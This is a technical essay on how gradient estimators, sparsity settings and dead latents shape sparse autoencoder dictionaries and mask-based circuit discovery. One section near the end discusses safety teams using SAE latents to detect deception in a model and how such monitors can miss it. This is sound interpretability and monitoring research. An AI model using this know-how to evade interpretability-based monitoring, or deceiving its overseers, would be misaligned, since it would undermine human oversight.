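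Two other formulas need care. The program stores t, the logarithm of the threshold, so by the chain rule the derivative with respect to t should be −e²ᵗ/ε inside the window. The printed formula, −eᵗ/ε, is the derivative with respect to the threshold. The missing factor is positive and changes slowly, so Adam would largely cancel it, as it does for weights in quantized networks. The second formula is the pre-act loss, which penalises the gap between the threshold and the latent's output fᵢ. An inactive latent's output is zero, so this version would lower the threshold without training the encoder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the pre-activation πᵢ instead, which fits the name and also trains the encoder to bring the latent closer to firing.

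The tanh penalty also undermines the proof that the threshold's gradient is a kernel density estimate. In the first recipe, the step function in the penalty has its own pseudo-derivative, which accounts for the full penalty on an active latent. The tanh penalty contributes to the threshold's gradient only through the JumpReLU, as the penalty's slope multiplied by the height of the jump. For example, with a threshold of 1.1 and a direction of length 1, switching the latent off reduces the penalty by tanh(4.4), or almost exactly 1, in units of λ. The slope is 4 just below the threshold and about 0.002 just above it, so the estimator averages them to about 2 and multiplies by 1.1, giving 2.2 instead of 1.

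Tuning λ can compensate for an error that is the same for every latent. But this estimate grows in proportion to the threshold while the true saving stays near 1, so latents with high thresholds are pushed harder towards being inactive, somewhat as they would be under an L1 penalty. The estimate also depends on how the penalty is coded. Conerly and colleagues write it with |fᵢ|, and automatic differentiation commonly treats the slope of |f| at zero as 0, which would make the estimate close to zero instead of 2.2.

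### Does the recipe change the result?

The recipes differ most noticeably in how soon L0 responds to the penalty. One researcher who has used both reports that, under the first, L0 barely fell and changing λ seemed to do nothing until about a billion tokens into training. The researcher never got that recipe to work on small artificial datasets. With Anthropic's recipe, L0 responded to λ from early in training, and it also worked on the artificial datasets.

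The first recipe's learning rate and starting threshold could explain much of this. It trains the logarithm of the threshold using Adam with a learning rate of 0.00007. Adam moves a parameter by about the learning rate at each step if the gradients are consistent, and by less if they are noisy. A tenfold rise in the threshold therefore takes at least 33,000 steps, or 135 million tokens, and noise from a narrow window would make it take much longer. Anthropic's recipe starts with a threshold about 17 times as high on the same scale (again with n = 4,096), so its threshold doesn't need to rise as much.

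Fewer than a billion tokens can be enough. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on 49 million tokens of medical text with a bandwidth of 0.001. These SAEs explained 15 to 20% more of the variance in the model's activations than the corresponding Gemma Scope SAEs. The training penalty pulled L0 towards a chosen target, which may have helped. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained for 8 billion tokens and checked that training had converged, so a slow start can't account for their results.

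Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested Anthropic's recipe on artificial activations made from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. The SAE's L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of λ. This is useful because an SAE with the wrong L0 learns wrong features, as the section on top-k selection explains. It isn't clear that the pseudo-derivative causes this stability, though, because ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, which need no pseudo-derivative, settle near the true L0 even more consistently on data of this kind.

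Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs on a billion tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B and tested them with sparse probing, which predicts a property of the text from a few latents, in this case 16. They compared JumpReLU with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch and ends up with one threshold for all latents. The two did about equally well at low L0, and JumpReLU did much better at high L0. They suspect that separate thresholds let each latent stay near its own correct value. If so, the advantage comes from the architecture, and any estimator that trained the thresholds well might produce it.

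A later experiment weakens the case that Anthropic's penalties are essential. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger artificial dataset with 16,384 known features, many correlated or arranged in hierarchies. They used the first recipe's procedure, but with a bandwidth and starting threshold of 1. Relative to the average length of the activations, which was 28, this bandwidth is about 36 times as wide as the original. A controller adjusted λ throughout training to reach a chosen L0. JumpReLU then performed well, and at an L0 of 20 or 25 its latents matched the known features almost exactly as well as BatchTopK's did. The wider bandwidth, the higher starting threshold and the controller could each explain the better result.

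Training's effect on what an analyst sees is clearer for latents that are active very often. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU SAEs with Gated SAEs, an earlier design. A Gated SAE with shared encoder weights computes the same kind of function as a JumpReLU SAE, but it is trained with an L1 penalty and an extra loss instead of a pseudo-derivative. JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens, which tend to be harder to interpret. There were fewer than 80 of these in a dictionary of 131,000 latents, or less than 0.06%.

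These frequently active latents depend on the training method, which is a reason to look for them in another kind of SAE before taking them as evidence that the language model itself uses a few concepts almost constantly. The kernel estimator probably isn't the cause, because TopK SAEs have no learned thresholds and had at least as many of these latents. The JumpReLU team guessed that an L1 penalty would remove them but didn't test this. Raters found randomly chosen latents from all three kinds of SAE about equally interpretable, so the difference affects only a small part of the dictionary.

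Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, found that learned thresholds can fail to keep L0 near its target when training adds random noise to the pre-activations. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on a one-layer language model with a target L0 of 256. The final L0 was 270 without noise, 331 with noise of standard deviation 0.22, 203 at 0.37, and 122 at 0.61. Baker and Li attribute the low values to noise pushing pre-activations below the threshold faster than the penalty can lower the threshold, but this doesn't explain the rise to 331.

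The noise also made it harder to compare the quality of the SAEs. Across all noise levels, SAEs that chose the same latents more consistently also reconstructed better. This relationship disappeared among SAEs with an L0 between 240 and 320, where consistency was almost constant while the share of variance explained ranged from 68% to 79%. Anyone who ignored L0 would have attributed to stable selection an effect that came from sparsity.

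Baker and Li changed the forward pass, so their results don't measure the bias of the threshold's gradient. But their other experiments show why it is risky to attribute a difference between two training recipes to any one change. They varied six small details of TopK-style SAEs one at a time, such as the starting scale of the decoder, and each change shifted at least one measure by more than seven times the typical spread between random seeds. Many of these shifts were small in absolute terms but large relative to the spread, because results varied so little between seeds. Anthropic's recipe changes at least nine things at once, so nobody knows how much of its effect comes from the estimator.

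### Changing one thing at a time

The kernel's shape is the only ingredient that researchers have varied on its own. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 9B with rectangular, triangular, Gaussian and Epanechnikov (parabola-shaped) kernels, and got nearly the same curves of reconstruction quality against L0. The team member explains in the comments that so few inputs fall inside the window that weighting them slightly better can't matter much. This may not hold for Anthropic's wider window.

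*Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports a similar test on DINOv2, a vision model, with Gaussian, Cauchy and Silverman kernels. The Silverman kernel gave the most stable and accurate reconstructions, but the choice of kernel had only a modest effect. Both tests measured reconstruction and didn't compare the dictionaries. Better reconstruction and sparsity don't establish that an SAE has found the true dictionary, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

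There is less evidence about the other two ingredients. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the effect of the bandwidth only in general terms, and informal reports disagree about which parameters should receive the pseudo-gradient. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the guide to a popular SAE library, lists the bandwidth and starting threshold among the settings that users choose. Two SAEs described only as "JumpReLU" may therefore have learned their thresholds from very different gradients.

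A matched comparison would take little compute on the artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*, where an SAE trains in about 20 minutes on one processor. One could keep the L0 penalty and starting threshold fixed and train with several bandwidths, with and without the encoder's boundary term. A controller could hold L0 constant so that sparsity didn't explain the differences. One could then test whether the latents match the known features better with one gradient than with another.

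A real language model has no known features to check against, so the comparison would also need several seeds for each setting. O'Neill and colleagues cite 2025 work by Paulo and Belrose showing that SAEs differing only in their random starting weights learn substantially different latents.

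## Sparse autoencoders with top-k selection

For each input, a TopK SAE keeps the k latents with the largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't have to learn activation thresholds as a JumpReLU SAE does. Since k fixes L0, training minimizes only the squared reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty or pseudo-derivative. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this design to train an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

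BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch. With k = 2 and a batch of two inputs, it keeps the four largest pre-activations, which may give three latents to one input and one to the other. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so an input's latents no longer depend on the other inputs in the batch. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) estimates the threshold from the selections made during training.

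### What the gradient leaves out

Suppose k = 2 and four latents have pre-activations of 3.0, 2.1, 2.0 and −0.5. The SAE keeps the first two. As in a mixture-of-experts router, backpropagation treats this selection as fixed. It gives exact slopes for the first two latents and zero for the third, even though raising the third latent's pre-activation by just over 0.1 would make the SAE keep it instead of the second.

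To see how large the missing boundary term can be, take an input for which latents i and j tie for the last place, both with pre-activation z. Let r be the part of the input that the other latents fail to reconstruct, and let every dictionary direction have length 1. The error is ‖r − zdᵢ‖² if the SAE keeps latent i and ‖r − zdⱼ‖² if it keeps latent j, so replacing j with i changes the loss by

2z(dⱼ − dᵢ) · r.

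With z = 1, dᵢ · r = 0.9 and dⱼ · r = 0.6, the swap would lower the loss by 0.6.

This omission probably does less harm than in a mixture-of-experts router, where an expert's score may have little to do with its output. In an SAE, the pre-activation used to select a latent is also the size of its contribution. If the encoder and decoder use the same directions and these are all perpendicular, dᵢ · r and dⱼ · r both equal z at a tie, and the boundary term is exactly zero. The directions in a large dictionary overlap, however, so some of the term remains.

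A straight-through estimator can give every latent a gradient. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) does this in a small adapter that fine-tunes a language model. If m is the hard mask of ones and zeros and m̃ = k · softmax(z/τ) is a soft version of it, each latent's output is its pre-activation times

m + m̃ − stopgrad(m̃).

Computing an inactive latent's contribution takes little work, so this gradient, unlike the one for Intern-S1-Pro's router, contains separate information about each unselected option.

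The gradient still extrapolates from a slope, so for an SAE's squared error it overstates the benefit of a swap at a tie by z²‖dᵢ − dⱼ‖². If the two directions in the example are perpendicular, the estimated change from replacing j with i is −2.6, while the true change is −0.6. The estimate for replacing i with j is −1.4, although that swap would raise the loss by 0.6. These errors cancel when equally many inputs fall on either side of the tie, as they do for JumpReLU's kernel, but not for a latent that is almost never selected.

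### Dead latents

A latent that never makes the top k, called a dead latent, gets no gradient, so neither its encoder weights nor its dictionary direction can improve. It can become active again only if something else changes, such as its competitors' pre-activations or the bias that all latents share. When Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with two million latents on GPT-2 without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died.

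Their main remedy is an auxiliary loss called AuxK. Let e = x − x̂ be the reconstruction error. AuxK takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and computes their own reconstruction ê of that error. The full loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²,

usually with α = 1/32. A latent counts as dead if it hasn't been active for 10 million tokens. Together with an encoder that starts out parallel to the decoder, AuxK reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in the largest SAE. Baker and Li hold e fixed in this term, so its gradient reaches only the dead latents and their dictionary directions. AuxK is still in use in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which applies it to latents from several layers at once.

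Ghost gradients are an earlier version of the same idea, introduced in January 2024 by Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton, two of Conerly's coauthors. They also reconstruct the error from dead latents alone, but replace ReLU with an exponential function and scale the result to half the length of the error. The exponential is positive and slopes upwards everywhere, so even a latent with a negative pre-activation gets a gradient. AuxK with a ReLU gives such latents no gradient. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) therefore uses a function with some slope below zero, and confirms on artificial data that this restores the gradient.

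Resampling needs no gradient. At intervals during training, it gives dead latents new weights that point towards whatever the SAE reconstructs badly.

None of these devices estimates the boundary term, because none measures whether the loss would fall if a dead latent displaced a live one. They all push dead latents towards the error left by the live latents. That error may contain a rare concept that still lacks a latent. If k is too small, it may also contain common features whose latents were not in the top k, and a revived latent could then learn a mixture of them.

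### Are revived latents different?

There is little direct evidence on this. Gao and colleagues saw no separate cluster of rarely active latents in their finished SAEs, so the revived latents don't stand out by how often they activate. Earlier SAEs with an L1 penalty did have such a cluster. In a replication, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda found that the cluster's dictionary directions were indistinguishable from random ones. Conerly and colleagues suggested that the penalty had suppressed these latents before they learned a useful direction. A latent that is occasionally active may therefore not represent anything.

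Adding a gradient can also change latents that were never dead. In the first implementation of ghost gradients, a bug marked every latent as dead at the start of training, and Conerly and colleagues found that fixing the bug made the training loss worse. The benefit of ghost gradients also depended on the rest of the training setup. It was large on one-layer models and small on larger ones, and by March 2024 Conerly and colleagues no longer saw a meaningful improvement. A later recipe in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, uses neither resampling nor ghost gradients because less than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training.

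A dictionary with fewer dead latents isn't necessarily better. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), AuxK cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 in an SAE with 9,216 latents, but the effect on retrieval, the SAE's intended use, remains untested. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that recipes with remedies for dead latents recovered known features substantially better. One of these remedies reserves a place for each latent's strongest activation in the batch. However, the recipes also changed the learning rate and sparsity, so the remedies may not account for all of the improvement. Both comparisons score whole dictionaries. Tracking the revived latents and comparing them with the rest would better show whether reviving latents improves the dictionary.

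### Dead before training begins

The missing gradient explains why dead latents stay dead, but not why they die in the first place. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained identical SAEs on many models. With the same gradient rule, almost no latents died on GPT-2, while 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

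They trace the difference to dimensions of the activations that are large and nearly constant across inputs. If μ is the average activation, a latent's pre-activation at the start of training is

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ).

The first part is the same for every input. If it is large and negative, no input can switch the latent on. If it is large and positive, the latent is on for everything and takes a place that others could have used. The severity of the problem depends on γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. Simon and colleagues estimate the share of latents that are negative on all of 100,000 inputs as

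Φ(−4.26/γ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For γ = 1 this is about one in 100,000, and for γ = 5 it is 20%. Many more latents have positive pre-activations but never make the top k. With γ = 5 and k = 64, a similar formula predicts that about 94% of 8,192 latents never do. Across 454 combinations of models and layers, the rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents was 0.82 for latents that are always negative and 0.89 for those that never make the top k.

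The shared bias could in principle learn to subtract μ, which would revive the negative latents, but it learns too slowly. On artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90% of latents were still dead after two million steps. AuxK didn't noticeably speed up the bias's learning, though it did keep other latents from dying during training.

Subtracting the mean in advance worked much better. It cut the share of latents dead at the start from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, another protein model, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. On ESM3, it also raised from 61 to 100 the number of known biological concepts, out of 187, that an SAE with 2,048 latents captured. Without centring, an SAE four times as large captured only 73. Someone who examined only the uncentred SAEs could have concluded that ESM3 doesn't represent the missing concepts.

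Latents can also die for reasons other than outliers. Gao and colleagues started their bias at the centre of the data, and GPT-2 has a low γ anyway, yet most of the latents in their two-million-latent SAE died without countermeasures. In the genomic model Evo1, 4 of 4,096 directions contain 99% of the variance, and 73% of latents were dead at the start even after centring. Rescaling the data to equal variance in every direction prevented this.

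### When the loss is lower for the wrong dictionary

A dictionary can also be wrong when no latent is dead and the gradient is exact. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that this happens when L0 is set too low. Their result is the main reason not to attribute every fault in a dictionary to the estimator.

Their smallest experiment has five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so an average of two are active per input. One feature is correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. When they set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, training moved the SAE away from it. The latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the feature they were all correlated with, and this component was negative when the correlation was negative.

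In the larger experiment, with 50 known features and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set L0 to 5 and compared the trained SAE with one they built from the correct features. The trained SAE had a lower mean squared error (2.73, compared with 4.88), but every one of its latents mixed features. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures but left many latents correct.

The reason is easiest to see with k = 1 and two perpendicular features of strength 1. Suppose only the first is active on 40% of inputs, both are active on another 40%, and neither on the rest. The correct dictionary can reconstruct only one of the two when both are active, which gives an average loss of 0.4. If the first latent's direction instead mixes the two features in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.154. A dictionary with one latent for the first feature and another for the sum of the two would have zero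 loss.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that with any number of perpendicular features, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum if some inputs have more than k active features. Take an input on which latent i is on and feature j is active but didn't get a place. Tilt the direction of latent i slightly towards feature j, from fᵢ to fᵢ + εfⱼ, and rescale it to length 1. If the features have strengths mᵢ and mⱼ, the error from these two features becomes

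(mᵢε − mⱼ)²/(1 + ε²),

whose slope at ε = 0 is −2mᵢmⱼ. With both strengths at 1 and ε = 0.1, the error falls from 1 to 0.80. On inputs where feature j is absent or has its own latent switched on, the error rises only in proportion to ε², by 0.01 or 0.02 in this example. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the expected loss.

The proof treats the selection as fixed when differentiating, on the grounds that exact ties have probability zero. That reason isn't sufficient in general, because a JumpReLU threshold has a boundary term even though inputs land exactly on it with probability zero. The result is still correct here because the theorem assumes perpendicular features and an encoder that matches the decoder, so the loss doesn't jump at a tie and the boundary term is zero. Ordinary backpropagation is therefore unbiased at the correct dictionary, and any other unbiased estimator would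 move training away from it in the same direction.

Under the theorem's assumptions, mixing is always positive, but the trained SAEs mixed in negative amounts of negatively correlated features and didn't mix uncorrelated ones. This is probably because the trained SAEs had a bias, which the theorem leaves out. The bias can supply an excluded feature's average contribution, so the other latents have to explain only deviations from that average, and the sign of those deviations depends on the correlation.

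The way L0 changed during training also mattered. When L0 started at 20 and fell to the correct value of 11, the SAE learned the correct features. When it started at 2 and rose to 11, many latents stayed wrong. Both SAEs ended with the same loss function, architecture and gradient rule, so training can get stuck in different dictionaries. A different gradient estimator could therefore also change which dictionary the SAE learns.

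### The check on Gemma 2 2B

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed an indirect test for the correct L0 in a real language model. If many latents contain part of the same feature, their directions become more alike, so the average absolute cosine between pairs of dictionary directions should be lowest near the correct L0. This held on the artificial data.

The researchers trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B at many values of L0. In layer 5, the average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing on more than 100 tasks also worked best at an L0 of about 200. The similarity hardly changed over a wide range above that, so it is more useful for ruling out a low L0 than for finding the best one. Most of the public SAEs the researchers looked up had an L0 below 100.

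This is good evidence that a low L0 harms real SAEs, though it doesn't prove that mixing is the cause. There may also be no single correct L0. In layer 12, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed worse, which suggests that the same L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

### What each encoder can detect

The architecture also restricts which concepts a latent can pick out. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, describe the region of activation space in which each kind of latent is on. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. A TopK latent is on within a wedge, where its pre-activation is among the k largest. The wedge suits concepts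 that differ in direction, and the fixed k suits concepts that all need the same number of latents.

As expected, in tests on artificial data, ReLU and JumpReLU latents couldn't isolate a cluster that no flat boundary separated from the rest, and TopK had high errors on clusters with more dimensions than k. Hindupur and colleagues' encoder, SpaDE, which uses distances from learned points and the sparsemax function, handled both cases. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK each carry out one step of minimising a reconstruction error with a different sparsity penalty.

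TopK and JumpReLU differ in encoder geometry as well as in gradient estimator, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the estimator. BatchTopK's geometry is closer to JumpReLU's because it uses a fixed threshold after training, which makes each latent active on a half-space of inputs.

### Scores against known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* allows a fairer test because its 16,384 features are constructed as linear directions. Its SAEs have 4,096 latents, on the assumption that real SAEs also have fewer latents than the model has features. The benchmark treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and computes an F1 score, which is high only if the latent is on for most inputs with the feature and few without it.

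The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88. Supervised linear classifiers trained on the same activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract.

JumpReLU and BatchTopK scored nearly the same on this benchmark, though only JumpReLU estimates the boundary term in its gradient. This is some of the best evidence that omitting the term does little harm to an SAE. It isn't conclusive, because the SAEs could have similar average scores but recover different features, and JumpReLU's sparsity penalty could offset some advantage of its gradient.

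Changes to the loss and the encoder had clearer effects. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the input from nested parts of the dictionary, had the best F1 scores despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed, had the best reconstruction but poor F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features in fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved and its latents got worse. Dead latents seem to explain why Matryoshka SAEs did worse at a low L0.

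### How much dictionaries differ between seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents were shared across random seeds. A 30% overlap between two SAEs trained with different gradient estimators would therefore not be evidence that the estimator mattered.

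Dictionaries learned by TopK SAEs varied more between seeds than those learned by ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. The missing gradient could contribute, because latents that happen to be selected early get trained and keep being selected, much like experts in a mixture-of-experts model. But ReLU latents also get no gradient when they are off, and the two kinds of SAE have different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

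Latents that fail to reappear aren't necessarily noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable latents contribute most to reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they cover directions that recur across seeds. For example, if a concept occupies a plane, one SAE may describe it with two perpendicular latents and another with the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Matching latents one by one would make the two dictionaries look different, although they span the same plane.

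### Finding the cause of a difference

To separate the possible causes, a researcher can change them one at a time, with several seeds for each setting.

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Starting weights and order of the data | Everything else |
| Estimator | Ordinary gradient or a straight-through one | Hard top-k selection, loss, k and centring |
| Loss | AuxK or nested reconstruction | Encoder, k and the rule for the backward pass |
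| Sparsity | k | Encoder, loss and the rule for the backward pass |
| Architecture | Kind of encoder or size of the dictionary | Loss, L0 and centring |

*SoftSAE* (2026) wouldn't be suitable for the estimator row. It uses a soft top-k in the forward pass until the last part of training, so it changes the loss as well as the gradient, as plain Gumbel-softmax does.

For each pair of SAEs, one can measure the share of latents that match and how much the spaces spanned by the unmatched latents overlap. The estimator has an effect if pairs trained with different estimators agree clearly less than pairs that differ only in their seed.

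Training can then be restarted from the dictionary learned with one estimator and continued with the other, much as Yin and colleagues did with rounded activations. If the dictionary doesn't change, it is stable under both estimators, and the original difference came from the path that training took. If it changes and the expected loss falls, the second estimator has led to an improvement that the first did not. If the loss rises and stays higher even with small steps, bias in the second estimator is the likely cause.

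### Safety work that depends on one latent

If a safety team searches a dictionary for a latent that detects deception and doesn't find one, the model may still represent deception. The latent might have appeared with another seed, or it might have died because nobody centred the activations. L0 might also be so low that deception is spread over latents for features that tend to accompany it. Before concluding that the concept is absent, the team should train more SAEs with different seeds and a higher L0. If it has labelled examples, it should also train a linear classifier directly on the activations, since such classifiers found features in *SynthSAEBench* that the SAEs missed.

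If the team does find the latent, a zero output on a particular input is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. Under TopK, a latent stays off whenever k others have larger pre-activations, however strongly the input expresses its concept. Gao and colleagues noticed that the two most frequently active latents in their GPT-2 SAEs seemed to be suppressed in this way. A monitor can avoid the problem by reading the latent's pre-activation instead of its output.

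A latent that appears under every seed can still be a mixture of features, because the loss favours the same mixtures each time when L0 is too low. Steering with such a latent would then strengthen several features at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this helps explain why steering with SAEs often gives disappointing results. In a safety test, another feature in the mixture might stop the model from deceiving, and the team would credit the wrong feature.

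## Circuits found by training a mask

Circuit discovery looks for the few parts of a trained model that produce a particular behaviour. Like a sparse autoencoder, it doesn't change the model it describes, so a biased estimator can distort only the description. In a common test case, the indirect object task, a prompt mentions Anna and Tom and ends with "Anna gave the ball to". The language model GPT-2 small answers "Tom", and the researcher looks for the parts of the network that determine the name. These parts can be weights, neurons, attention heads, dictionary latents, or the edges that carry one component's output to a later component's input.

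Mask-based methods freeze the model and give each part a switch z. With z = 1 the part works normally. With z = 0 a substitute ã replaces its output a. The substitute may be zero, the part's average output, or its output on a prompt with different names. In general the part passes on za + (1 − z)ã. Training adjusts the switches to minimise

(difference from the full model's answers) + λ × (number of switches on),

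and the parts that stay on are the circuit. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, far too many to try every combination, so the switches need a gradient estimator.

### The hard concrete distribution

The most common choice comes from *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, by Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), who wanted to remove weights from a network while training it. They considered the score-function estimator too noisy and straight-through too biased. The drawback of Gumbel-softmax is that its blends never reach exactly zero.

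Their solution starts from Gumbel-softmax with two options. Draw u between 0 and 1 and compute

s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β),

where training adjusts log α and β is the temperature. Then stretch s slightly beyond both ends and clip it:

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)).

Any s below 1/12 now gives exactly 0, and any s above 11/12 gives exactly 1. The noise term log u − log(1 − u) falls below a value x with probability sigmoid(x), so the probability that the switch is at least partly on is

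P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid(log α + β log 11).

The sum of these probabilities is the expected L0, or the expected number of nonzero switches. It is a smooth function of log α, so the penalty has an exact gradient. With log α = 0 and β = 0.5, a switch is fully off 23% of the time, fully on 23% of the time and in between 54% of the time.

The rest of the loss has to be estimated by sampling. Clipping keeps z continuous, so the gradient misses no boundary term. As with Gumbel-softmax, the gradient is unbiased for the softened network but biased for the hard one, which here is the circuit. A clipped draw has zero slope, so only draws that leave a part partially on provide gradient information about how useful it is.

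### Rounding the switches

After training, Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and set each switch to min(1, max(0, 1.2 sigmoid(log α) − 0.1)). A switch is therefore a fraction whenever its log α lies between about −2.4 and 2.4. This is harmless for compression, because the network can keep a weight multiplied by 0.6. But a circuit has to include a part or leave it out, so the analyst must round each fraction to 0 or 1.

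Training a mask can go wrong when two parts do the same job and either is enough alone. Suppose the loss is the square of the amount by which the sum of their switches, z₁ + z₂, falls short of 1, plus 0.1 for each part kept. The loss is then 0.2 with both parts, 0.1 with one, and 1 with neither. The table shows where the switches, which start almost equal, end up under three training rules.

| Training rule | Resting values | Parts left after rounding at 0.5 | Total |
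|---|---|---|---|
| Soft switches without noise | 0.475 and 0.475 | Neither | 1 |
| Random on/off switches, exact gradient | 1 and 0 | One | 0.1 |
| Random on/off switches, straight-through | 0.78 and 0.78 | Both | 0.2 |

With soft switches and a penalty of 0.1(z₁ + z₂), the loss is lowest when z₁ + z₂ = 0.95, and splitting that sum unequally doesn't lower the loss further. If the split is equal, each switch is at 0.475, so a cut-off of 0.5 removes both parts and destroys the behaviour, while a cut-off of 0.45 keeps both.

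If the switches are on at random with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected total is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + 0.1(p₁ + p₂). The exact gradient first raises both probabilities to about 0.9. Any small difference between them then grows until one switch is fully on and the other is off. The average straight-through gradient for each switch is −2(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + 0.1, leaving out the factor for the sigmoid's slope. It pushes both switches in the same direction, so it can't turn one on and the other off.

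Training with the exact gradient removes one of two working parts because doing so lowers the penalty, and a better estimator wouldn't prevent this. The other two outcomes are failures of training.

Hard concrete switches should stall less often than the noiseless ones in the table. Li and Janson say they use sampling to avoid local minima between off and on. The penalty also helps, because a switch with log α = 0 and β = 0.5 has an average value of 0.5 but incurs 77% of the full penalty.

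Some switches evidently still end up at intermediate values. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) use the average value of all the switches as the share to keep, then search for the cut-off that keeps that share. The cut-offs usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. If every switch had ended near 0 or 1, a cut-off of 0.5 would have worked. In the two-part example, their rule would keep about one part, the one whose switch happened to be slightly higher.

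Rounding can also disconnect a circuit. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) searches for the cut-off that removes about 98% of edges, and notes that the remaining edges may not form a path from the input to the output.

### Four methods and their estimators

| Method | What has a switch | Switch in the forward pass | Gradient | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing | Weights, neurons or whole matrices | Hard concrete | Ordinary, through the sample | Zero |
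| Edge Pruning | Edges | Hard concrete | Ordinary, through the sample | Output on an altered prompt |
| DiscoGP | Weights and edges | Random, 0 or 1 | Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | Zero |
| OpenAI's pruning | Neurons and channels | Fixed threshold, 0 or 1 | Pseudo-derivative | Average output |

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) introduced subnetwork probing in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*. They searched the language model BERT for subnetworks that label parts of speech, parse sentences or recognise names, while training a small classifier on top. Later work using the method, such as *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), rounds the switches at a threshold.

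Training a mask can make a network perform a task that its weights had not learned, so Cao and colleagues also trained masks on versions of BERT with random weights. When they randomised everything except the word embeddings, parsing accuracy fell from 86.9% to 54.3%, but part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 93.4% to 87.5%. Most of the success on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about what BERT's layers had learned.

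In the trained model, the surviving weights for parts of speech were in lower layers than those for parsing, and those for names were higher still. In the randomised control model, the surviving weights were spread evenly across layers. The estimator was the same for both models, so the estimator alone can't have created the ordering.

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, has a second set of switches that can cut all of a component's outgoing edges at once. With edge switches alone, removing enough edges during training was difficult.

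*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DiscoGP, which trains its switches with straight-through Gumbel-softmax. This avoids fractional values but gives biased gradients. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies DiscoGP to speech models.

Yu and colleagues compare DiscoGP with subnetwork probing, but they describe this baseline as a special case of DiscoGP with the edge switches held on. Both methods would then use the same estimator, so the comparison would not test straight-through against hard concrete.

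The most detailed circuits come from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they train small models on Python code, keeping most weights at zero. In one model, a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges determines whether a string is closed with a single or a double quotation mark. To find such circuits, they train a mask that switches each node on or off with a step function, using the slope of a sigmoid as its pseudo-derivative. As with rounded weights, the switches don't depend on the input, so the pseudo-derivative has no boundary term to estimate.

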